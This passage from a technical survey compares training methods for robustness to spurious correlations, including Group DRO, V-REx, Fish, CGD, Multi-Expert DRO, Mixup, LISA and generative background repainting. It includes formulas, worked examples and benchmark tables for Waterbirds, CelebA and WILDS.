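Salaudeen and Koyejo report average accuracy comparable to existing methods and better worst-domain accuracy on both synthetic and real data. But worst-domain accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on a minority group, as happens with the background rule when each background is a domain.

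## Do objectives built on each group's loss or gradient do better?

Group DRO gives the most weight to the groups with the highest losses, and on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI it achieves far higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. This gain depends mainly on stopping the network from fitting the training set perfectly, and it disappears on most datasets whose test domains don't appear in the training data. Later methods use the spread of the losses or the agreement between gradients instead of the highest loss, but they improve only slightly on a well-tuned Group DRO.

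### The online update

Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest group loss by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternating between two updates. With $\ell_g$ as the current loss on group $g$, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ as step sizes, the updates are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q \ell_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta)$$

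The first shifts weight towards groups with high losses, and the second trains the network on the weighted loss. (The actual algorithm estimates the losses from small batches.)

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 (landbirds over land), 0.9 (landbirds over water), 1.6 (waterbirds over land) and 0.2 (waterbirds over water). With $\eta_q = 1$, the exponentials are 1.11, 2.46, 4.95 and 1.22. Dividing each by their sum, 9.74, gives new weights of about 0.11, 0.25, 0.51 and 0.13. Waterbirds over land now have half the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. If the losses stayed the same for five steps, that group would have 97% of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as the network trains on that group, which slows the growth of its weight.

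Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. By changing the group weights gradually instead, they could also prove that, for convex losses, the error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

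### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

If a network's loss is close to zero on every training example, so is each group's loss and any weighted average of the group losses. The network is then nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. If the losses in the worked step were 1,000 times smaller, the step would raise the largest weight only from 0.25 to 0.2502. Many such steps could still shift the weights, but the weights would multiply gradients that are almost zero.

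Group DRO controls only the training loss, not the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a group's test loss and its training loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways of stopping the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The first was a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. They raised the multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

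The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM: training | ERM: test | Group DRO: training | Group DRO: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | Strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
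| | Early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It helped by 17 points on Waterbirds, although the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. The group weights probably influenced which features the network learned before it fit the training data perfectly.

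Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. When a network cannot fit every example, ERM leaves it less accurate on the small groups. Group DRO keeps the small groups accurate but lowers average test accuracy by up to three points.

The gaps in the regularised rows exaggerate group DRO's benefit over ERM, since nobody would choose an ERM setting that scores 6.7%. When Sagawa and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, group DRO scored 91.4% against ERM's 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 66.4% on MultiNLI.

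Part of that result comes from an adjustment for group size. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss on the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.03 to the loss on the 3,498 landbirds over land, so training pushes the smallest group's loss lower than the others. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting $C$ to 4 overcorrected, so the model did better on small groups but worse on large ones.

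### Could fixed weights do the same?

Group DRO ends up giving small groups more weight, but a researcher could also set higher weights for them before training. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, three to six points below Group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, lower than with ERM. Fixed weights don't adjust to how hard each group is to fit, and on MultiNLI they gave the smallest group too much weight.

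For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the Group DRO solution among its optima, though finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and then suitable weights may not exist. Suppose that a model has only three possible settings, with these losses on two groups:

| Setting | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss |
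|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses C, but weighted training never does, because for any fixed weights that sum to one, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares Group DRO with deep feature reweighting (DFR), a form of last-layer retraining. Group DRO generally corrected the models more strongly but took longer to converge. On one version of a synthetic dataset of squares, the model misclassified nearly all minority examples before correction and about half afterwards, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell.

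### V-REx and the variance of losses

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces V-REx, which adds a penalty on the variance of the domain losses to their sum:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \text{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \ldots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

Differentiating this with respect to one domain's loss gives the weight that the domain receives in each training step, where $\bar R$ is the mean loss:

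$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar R)$$

Applied to the four losses in the worked example, whose mean is 0.7, the formula gives the following weights, scaled to sum to one.

| Group | Loss | Group DRO, one step | V-REx, β = 1 | V-REx, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.50 |
| Landbird over water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Waterbird over land | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1.38 |
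| Waterbird over water | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.38 |

With a small penalty, V-REx is milder than Group DRO. Once $\beta$ exceeds 3.3 in this example, the weight on landbirds over land becomes negative, so training pushes up the loss on the group that the model handles best. This can't happen in Group DRO because its weights are always positive.

Negative weights protect against test domains more extreme than any in training, such as the Colored MNIST test domain, where colour usually indicates the wrong label. A model with equal losses in both training domains is less likely to depend on colour. In group shift, however, the test data are mixtures of the training groups, and raising the loss on an easy group does not by itself lower the loss on the worst one.

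In the earlier squared-error calculation for Colored MNIST, Group DRO with the two training domains as groups would select the colour predictor, because that predictor's higher domain loss, 0.325, is below the shape predictor's 0.375. V-REx would select the shape predictor over that colour predictor when $\beta$ is above 49, and over a colour predictor of any scale when $\beta$ is above 96. With trained networks, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, slightly above IRM, while Group DRO reached 22.3%, about five points above ERM. The paper marks some of these results as obtained by tuning on the test set.

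V-REx also performed better than IRM when the mix of digit classes differed between training domains. In one such test, which tried 340 random combinations of settings, V-REx beat chance with only 4.4% of them and IRM with none.

V-REx goes wrong when a domain has a high loss because its labels are noisy. Suppose that $X_1$ causes a numerical label $Y = X_1 + N_Y$, where $N_Y$ is noise, and that $X_2 = Y + N_2$ is an effect of the label. For the prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$, the error contains the term $(b - 1)N_Y$. If the amount of label noise differs between domains, the losses can be equal only if $b = 1$. The best value of $a$ is then 0, so the model ignores the cause and relies entirely on the effect. IRM does much better in such cases because it compares average labels rather than losses.

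Like Group DRO, V-REx has little effect on a network that already fits the training data, since losses near zero have almost no variance. But a strong penalty at the start of training pushes the network towards making the same prediction for every input. On Colored MNIST, increasing the penalty worked best after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise examples.

V-REx's penalty made little difference on photographs and drawings. V-REx scored 85.8% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ERM, and 66.7% on Office-Home, compared with 67.5% for ERM. Qiao and Low's results on clean Waterbirds and CelebA data were similarly mixed.

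### Fish and agreement between gradients

Two domains can have the same loss for different reasons, so we need their gradients, not just their losses, to tell whether learning from one helps the other. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the gradients of the losses in two domains, a small gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ on the first loss changes the second by about $-\alpha\, G_1 \cdot G_2$. If the inner product is positive, the step reduces both losses.

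Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward this agreement. For $S$ domains, they subtract the average inner product from the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) - \gamma\, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

Minimising this directly takes a lot of computation, because the gradient of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives. Their algorithm, Fish, avoids calculating them by training a copy of the network on one batch from each domain in random order, then moving the original network part of the way towards the copy.

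A Taylor expansion shows why this rewards agreement. Take two domains, with $H_1$ and $H_2$ as the matrices of second derivatives of their losses. The first step moves the copy to $\theta - \alpha G_1$. At that point the second domain's gradient is approximately $G_2 - \alpha H_2 G_1$, so after both steps the copy has moved by

$$-\alpha(G_1 + G_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 G_1$$

Visiting the domains in the opposite order replaces $H_2 G_1$ with $H_1 G_2$. The product rule gives $\nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2) = H_1 G_2 + H_2 G_1$, so the average over the two orders is

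$$-\alpha(G_1 + G_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2)$$

The first term is an ordinary training step, and the second moves the network towards parameters where the gradients agree. Fish gets this second term without computing second derivatives, but the researcher can no longer set its weight $\gamma$ directly.

Shi and colleagues first tested Fish on drawings of squares and ovals in which each training domain had its own pair of colours, one per shape. The test images had randomly assigned colours. With 10 or more domains, Fish was over 90% accurate, while ERM stayed close to chance until there were more than 20. Fish ran about ten times faster than direct optimisation of the inner product.

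The next experiments used six WILDS datasets. The measure for Amazon, a dataset of product reviews, is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The measure for iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, is macro F1, which gives each species equal weight.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group DRO | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 69.1 ± 1.8 | 72.8 |
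| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 31.4 ± 2.1 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy (%) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 74.7 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 (%) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 22.0 |

Fish had its largest gain over ERM on CivilComments, the only pure case of group shift among the six datasets. Shi and colleagues' own run of ERM scored 58.1% there, while IRM scored 66.3%, reweighting 66.2% and CORAL 65.6%. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for Fish, apparently because a fraction was rounded, so it is unclear how reliable Fish's 3.7-point lead over Group DRO is.

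Agreement between gradients may not explain the whole gain, because Fish, as written, also takes one batch from every domain in each round, which gives rare domains as much weight as common ones. An experiment that replaced the domain batches with random ones helps separate the two effects. Accuracy on the coloured shapes fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. The differences were much smaller on real images: 34.3% with domain batches against 33.4% with random ones on FMoW, 85.5% against 83.9% on PACS, and 68.6% against 66.5% on Office-Home. Dividing the data by domain therefore matters most when the domains differ in an obvious spurious feature.

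### Favouring groups that help the others

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, brought the idea of interaction between domains to group shift. Their method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favours the group whose training step would most reduce the total loss over all groups. With $g_i$ as the gradient for group $i$, a step on group $j$ changes the total by approximately

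$$\sum_i \ell_i(\theta - \eta g_j) - \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) \approx -\eta \sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$$

so the best group is the one with the largest $\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$. The sizes of gradients vary greatly during training, so Piratla and colleagues keep only their directions and use the losses to set the scale. The weight $\alpha_i$ of each group changes gradually:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \exp\big(\eta_\alpha \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\big)}{\sum_s \alpha_s \exp\big(\eta_\alpha \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_s \ell_j}\,\cos(g_s, g_j)\big)}$$

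The network then takes a step along the weighted sum of the group gradients. If the gradients are all at right angles to each other, only the term with $j = i$ remains and the exponent is $\eta_\alpha \ell_i$, as in the Group DRO update. The earlier losses would then give the same weights of 0.11, 0.25, 0.51 and 0.13.

Now suppose three of the gradients point in the same direction, while the gradient of the group with loss 1.6 has a cosine of −0.5 with each of them. With the same losses and a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.19, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.22. The group with loss 0.9 gets the largest weight because training on it also lowers the loss of two other groups. The group with the highest loss gets less than half the weight Group DRO would give it.

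The difference between Group DRO and CGD matters when a group's high loss comes from wrong labels. In one experiment, Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with the same correct rule for all three. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. A perfectly calibrated classifier that used the correct rule would still have an average log loss of 0.50 on that group, while its loss on the other two could approach zero. Group DRO therefore trained only on the noisy group. CGD spread its weight more widely and had a worst-group test loss of 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group DRO. With digit images and a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% for CGD and 85.9% for Group DRO.

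Tiny groups can cause a similar problem for Group DRO. In another experiment, the correct boundary rotated by 30 degrees from one group to the next, and the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples. Group DRO split its weight between the two extreme groups, so two examples received half of it. CGD trained mostly on the middle group, whose boundary was the best compromise. Its worst-group loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for Group DRO.

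The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on the larger datasets. In the version of Colored MNIST used here, the largest group is 1,000 times the size of the smallest.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights by group size | Group DRO | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 7.2 ± 2.1 | 48.5 ± 11.5 | 65.6 ± 5.9 |
| Waterbirds | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 85.0 ± 1.5 | 88.9 ± 0.8 |
| CelebA | 45.2 ± 0.9 | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 90.0 ± 0.8 |
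| MultiNLI | 69.0 ± 1.2 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 76.6 ± 0.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | not tested | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 69.1 ± 1.9 |

CGD beat Group DRO on the three image datasets and matched it on the two text datasets. However, its 88.9% on Waterbirds is below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with Group DRO, so its lead there may reflect how well each method was tuned. On new domains, CGD did not improve on ERM. It scored 69.4% on Camelyon17, against 70.3% for ERM, and 32.0% in the worst region of FMoW, against 32.3% for ERM. Group DRO was slightly lower on both.

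Piratla and colleagues prove that CGD approaches a stationary point of the group-average loss, which weights every group equally. For a convex loss, training with equal group weights would also find that solution. Any advantage CGD has in a deep network must therefore come from the path that training takes, for instance because it learns shared features before it fits the exceptions.

### A separate classifier for each domain

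Recent extensions mostly change the set of distributions a model is trained to handle. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a hierarchy of such sets, and *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also treats the distribution within each group as uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) derives Group DRO from a more general problem that compares distributions by the distances between their points. If only points in the same group are at the required distance from one another, the permitted distributions are the groups. The result covers only groups of equal size, and the groups in Waterbirds differ in size.

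Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, change the network as well. Their method, Multi-Expert DRO, keeps one shared feature extractor but gives each of the $m$ training domains its own final classifier, called a head. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the loss of head $i$ on data from domain $j$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{i} R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{\Lambda} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \Big]$$

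where $\Lambda$ ranges over all sets of non-negative weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ that sum to one. The first term trains each head on its own domain. The second covers every pairing of head and domain, so the four Waterbirds groups produce 16 losses instead of 4, and 300 domains would produce 90,000.

As in Group DRO, the worst mixture puts all its weight on one loss, here the highest loss of any classifier head on any training domain. The larger set therefore adds combinations of classifier and domain, but its data are still mixtures of the training domains, so protection against new domains has to come from better shared features.

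The pairings between different heads and domains are essential when each domain is a single group. Without them, the head for waterbirds over land could minimise its own loss by always predicting "waterbird". The second term penalises this because the same head must also classify landbirds.

The domain of a test image is unknown, so by default Jeong and colleagues average the outputs of all the heads. They also tried a gating network that weights the heads separately for each image.

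| Data | Shift | Measure | ERM | Group DRO | Multi-Expert DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 23.5 ± 3.8 | 84.1 ± 2.4 | 86.3 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | Group | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 39.2 ± 2.1 | 85.7 ± 2.2 | 89.4 ± 1.2 |
| Eight SubpopBench datasets | Group | Mean worst-group accuracy (%) | 57.6 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Domain | Accuracy (%) | 84.2 ± 2.1 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 87.8 ± 1.9 |
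| iWildCam | Domain | Macro F1 (%) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 31.5 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap | Both | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |

The gating network raised the SubpopBench mean to 70.0%, compared with 68.7% for simple reweighting. Waterbirds and Living17 account for almost two-thirds of Multi-Expert DRO's 2.1-point gain over Group DRO on that benchmark. The two methods are within about half a point of each other on MultiNLI, MetaShift and CheXpert.

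Jeong and colleagues tested whether averaging several heads was enough by training them independently with the Group DRO objective. These heads scored 67.8%, so most of the gain comes from the new objective. But this control does not separate the new objective's two terms. The first term may matter a lot, because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA peaked at $\gamma = 0.5$ and declined when the worst pairing had more influence.

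On the datasets with new domains, Multi-Expert DRO beats Group DRO by a wide margin but ERM by much less. The Camelyon17 comparison also depends on pretraining, because the ERM score in the table is for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, ERM scored 70.8%, close to Group DRO's 68.4%. On iWildCam, Multi-Expert DRO's half-point lead over ERM is within the noise. PovertyMap gives the best evidence of a gain under mixed shifts, although Multi-Expert DRO's lead of 0.04 over ERM there is smaller than ERM's standard deviation of 0.06.

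## Does mixing or altering examples across domains help?

Mixing examples can greatly improve worst-group accuracy if the pairs are chosen to break the link between the label and the spurious attribute. Most of that gain comes from the extra weight these pairs give to small groups. Repainting backgrounds with an image generator has roughly matched the best simpler methods on Waterbirds and beaten them on MetaShift.

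### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train a network on weighted averages of random pairs of examples:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

In Mixup, a blend of 70% waterbird and 30% landbird has a label that is 70% "waterbird". The blending weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. A small $\alpha$ keeps most blends close to one of the two originals. Training on blends encourages predictions to change gradually between examples, which makes memorisation harder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mixup reduced one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

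Random pairs leave a spurious correlation exactly as strong as before. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and $a$ be 1 for a water background, and 0 otherwise. Mixing multiplies both variances and the covariance by the same factor, $c = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2]$, so

$$\text{Corr}(\tilde y, \tilde a) = \frac{c\,\text{Cov}(y,a)}{\sqrt{c\,\text{Var}(y)\; c\,\text{Var}(a)}} = \text{Corr}(y,a)$$

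which is 0.87 for Waterbirds. About 90% of random pairs there consist of two majority images. In those blends the share of water always equals the share of waterbird in the label, so a network could fit them by measuring how much water is visible.

Results for Mixup on group shift are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 78.2% but lowered it on CelebA from 62.6% to 57.8%. They searched over values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10,000. Many of these trials may have blended images too strongly, since Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best on ImageNet.

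Mixup's resistance to wrong labels doesn't carry over to datasets with spurious correlations either. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half of the CIFAR-10 training labels, Mixup cut the final test error from 44.6% to 12.7%. But Mixup did worse than ERM in Qiao and Low's tests with flipped labels on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Two rules for choosing pairs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, keep Mixup's formula but restrict the pairs. Their method, LISA, treats each background in Waterbirds as a domain. At each training step it picks one of two rules at random:

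- **Intra-label:** mix two examples with the same label from different domains.
- **Intra-domain:** mix two examples with different labels from the same domain.

The table shows one pair of each kind and a typical random pair. Each blend is 70% of the first image and 30% of the second.

| Choice of pair | First image | Second image | Water in the background | "Waterbird" in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
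| Random | Waterbird over water | Landbird over land | 70% | 70% |
| Intra-label | Waterbird over water | Waterbird over land | 70% | 100% |
| Intra-domain | Waterbird over land | Landbird over land | 0% | 70% |

A network that used the share of water as its prediction would be exactly right on the random pair, 30 points off on the intra-label pair and 70 points off on the intra-domain pair.

With a symmetric $\lambda$, each rule removes the correlation completely. Under the intra-label rule, the share of water has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds. Under the intra-domain rule, the share of "waterbird" in the label has the same distribution over water and over land, so the network has to use the birds to predict it.

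Both rules also give the small groups more weight. Every intra-label blend of waterbirds contains one of the 56 waterbirds over land, and so does every intra-domain blend over land. If the first image of each pair were drawn at random from the training set and the two rules were equally likely, those 56 images would supply 24% of the blended material, compared with 1.2% under ERM. In their group-shift experiments, Yao and colleagues went further and drew a batch from each group at every step. A fair test of LISA therefore needs to compare it with controls that also balance the groups.

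### What the choice of pairs adds

Yao and colleagues ran such controls, combining reweighting with either ordinary Mixup or mixing within each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Mixup | 3.1 ± 2.4 | 56.2 ± 0.2 | 46.4 ± 0.5 | 67.2 ± 1.2 |
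| Mixing inside groups | 24.0 ± 1.1 | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 69.2 ± 0.8 |
| Reweighting | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| Reweighting and Mixup | 71.8 ± 0.1 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 66.1 ± 1.4 |
| Reweighting and mixing inside groups | 71.6 ± 0.2 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 1.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.1 |

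LISA beat ERM by 25 points on Waterbirds, but reweighting alone accounts for 24 of those points. Across the four datasets, LISA led the best reweighted control by one to three points. On Colored MNIST, LISA came close to the 75% ceiling set by the flipped labels. Tuning could account for some of its lead on CelebA, since Yang and colleagues reached 89.7% with reweighting alone, although they chose the settings using the test set.

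An experiment with balanced data supports the claim that LISA works by breaking the correlation. When Yao and colleagues equalised the group sizes in advance, LISA did about as well as ERM, and ordinary Mixup did better than both.

Yao and colleagues also tested each rule separately on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. Both rules helped, and intra-domain mixing did slightly better than intra-label mixing. They suggest that the intra-domain rule helps most when the correlation is strong, and the intra-label rule when it is weaker or there are many domains. They used only the intra-label rule on CivilComments, which has eight identities. The measurements behind this advice are uncertain. Yao and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.87 between identity and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Yang and colleagues report 0.19.

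To check whether LISA's predictions were more invariant, Yao and colleagues tried to predict the background from the network's outputs. They were right 95.0% of the time with ERM and 90.3% with LISA. This is weak evidence, because in the training set the background can be predicted from the true label alone 95.0% of the time, so even a perfect bird classifier could score badly. Their other measure avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for each label across backgrounds. The divergence between those outputs was 1.89 with ERM and 0.13 with LISA.

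### The theory in outline

Yao and colleagues' theory assumes two equally common classes and two equally common domains, with normally distributed features. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the class means within a domain, and $\delta$ the difference between the domain means within a class. If each minority group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the overall difference between the class means is

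$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (1 - 4\alpha)\,\delta$$

With four equal groups, $\alpha$ is ¼ and the second term is zero. When 95% of each class comes from its usual domain, $\alpha$ is 0.025 and the difference includes 90% of the background effect $\delta$. ERM learns from this difference, and random mixing does not change it. In LISA's blends, only $\Delta$ is associated with the label.

Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and Mixup when the spurious correlation is strong enough, along with some technical conditions. The result holds up to an error term of order

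$$\frac{p\log n}{n} + \frac{p}{\alpha n}$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of examples. The term is small only if minority examples far outnumber features. Waterbirds has an average of 120 images per minority group and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the second fraction is about 17 and the theorem guarantees nothing there. It also holds for any mixture of the two rules, so it cannot explain why one did better. A second theorem extends the result to a new domain, provided that the classes differ by the same $\Delta$ there and the domain's position meets further conditions.

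### Results on new domains

Yao and colleagues also tested LISA, using only the intra-label rule, on five datasets whose test domains are absent from training. One of them, RxRx1, contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The test images come from experimental batches not used in training.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Mixup | Mixing inside groups | LISA |
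|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy (%) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 | 75.5 ± 6.7 | 77.1 ± 6.5 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 0.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy (%) | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 24.4 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 | 53.8 ± 0.6 | 54.7 |
| MetaShift (shelf) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 52.7 ± 0.5 | 54.2 ± 0.7 |

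LISA was best on all five datasets, whereas Group DRO did not beat ERM on any of them. Four of LISA's gains are between one and three points. The fifth, seven points on Camelyon17, may partly reflect pretraining. Yao and colleagues describe their network as pretrained, but their ERM score matches the one in earlier papers. Jeong and colleagues found that pretraining greatly improved ERM on this dataset.

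On MetaShift, LISA's lead over the best other method grew from 1.2 to 3.3 points as the training photographs of dogs became less like the test photographs.

On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, LISA did best when it mixed any two images with the same label, regardless of domain. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the weak association between domain and label in those datasets. The results on these three datasets are therefore not evidence for mixing across domains.

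### LISA without group labels

Ignoring the domains would not work on Waterbirds. If LISA paired waterbirds at random, both birds would be over water in 90% of the pairs. Blending would reduce the variation in background within each class but not the difference between the classes. With the Beta(2, 2) weights that Yao and colleagues used, the correlation between background and label would rise from 0.87 to 0.91.

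Without attribute labels, LISA cannot apply either of its rules and becomes ordinary Mixup. In SubpopBench's results for unknown attributes, the two methods had identical scores and standard deviations on all 12 datasets, including 77.5 ± 0.7% on Waterbirds. With known attributes, LISA scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and Mixup scored 78.2%.

LISA also needs training data that contains suitable pairs. In the shelf version of MetaShift, cats and dogs share no training context, so the intra-domain rule has no pairs to mix. The intra-label rule can mix a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed, but it cannot produce an example of a cat outdoors.

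### Repainting the background

An image generator can create the missing combinations. The method in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* has five steps on Waterbirds:

1. An object detector finds the bird, and a second model traces its outline.
2. A generator called FLUX.1-Fill repaints everything outside the outline four times, from prompts for an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest floor.
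3. The software pastes the original bird back with a blurred edge and discards the image if the detector no longer finds a bird.
4. The network learns to give similar features to images of the same bird on different backgrounds.
5. The network then trains as a classifier, first with equal group weights and then with Group DRO. Each generated image keeps the bird's label and belongs to the group of its new background.

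Every bird gets two water and two land backgrounds, so the number of waterbirds over land rises from 56 to 2,204 and the number of landbirds over water rises from 184 to 7,548. The correlation between background and label falls from 0.87 to about 0.15.

The fourth step uses a contrastive loss. For image $m$, whose partner $p(m)$ shows the same bird on another background, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_{p(m)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n \ne m} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_m, z_n)/\tau\big)}$$

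where $z$ stands for an image's features, sim for their cosine similarity and $\tau$ for a constant, here 0.2. The sum covers all the other images in the batch. Features that describe the background would make two different birds on lakes look alike and the same bird on a lake and a mountain look different, so they would raise the loss.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. DaC recombines parts of existing images, and *DDB* (2025) uses a generator to change the object.

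| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift (shelf) | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 81.9 ± 2.2 |
| DaC | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
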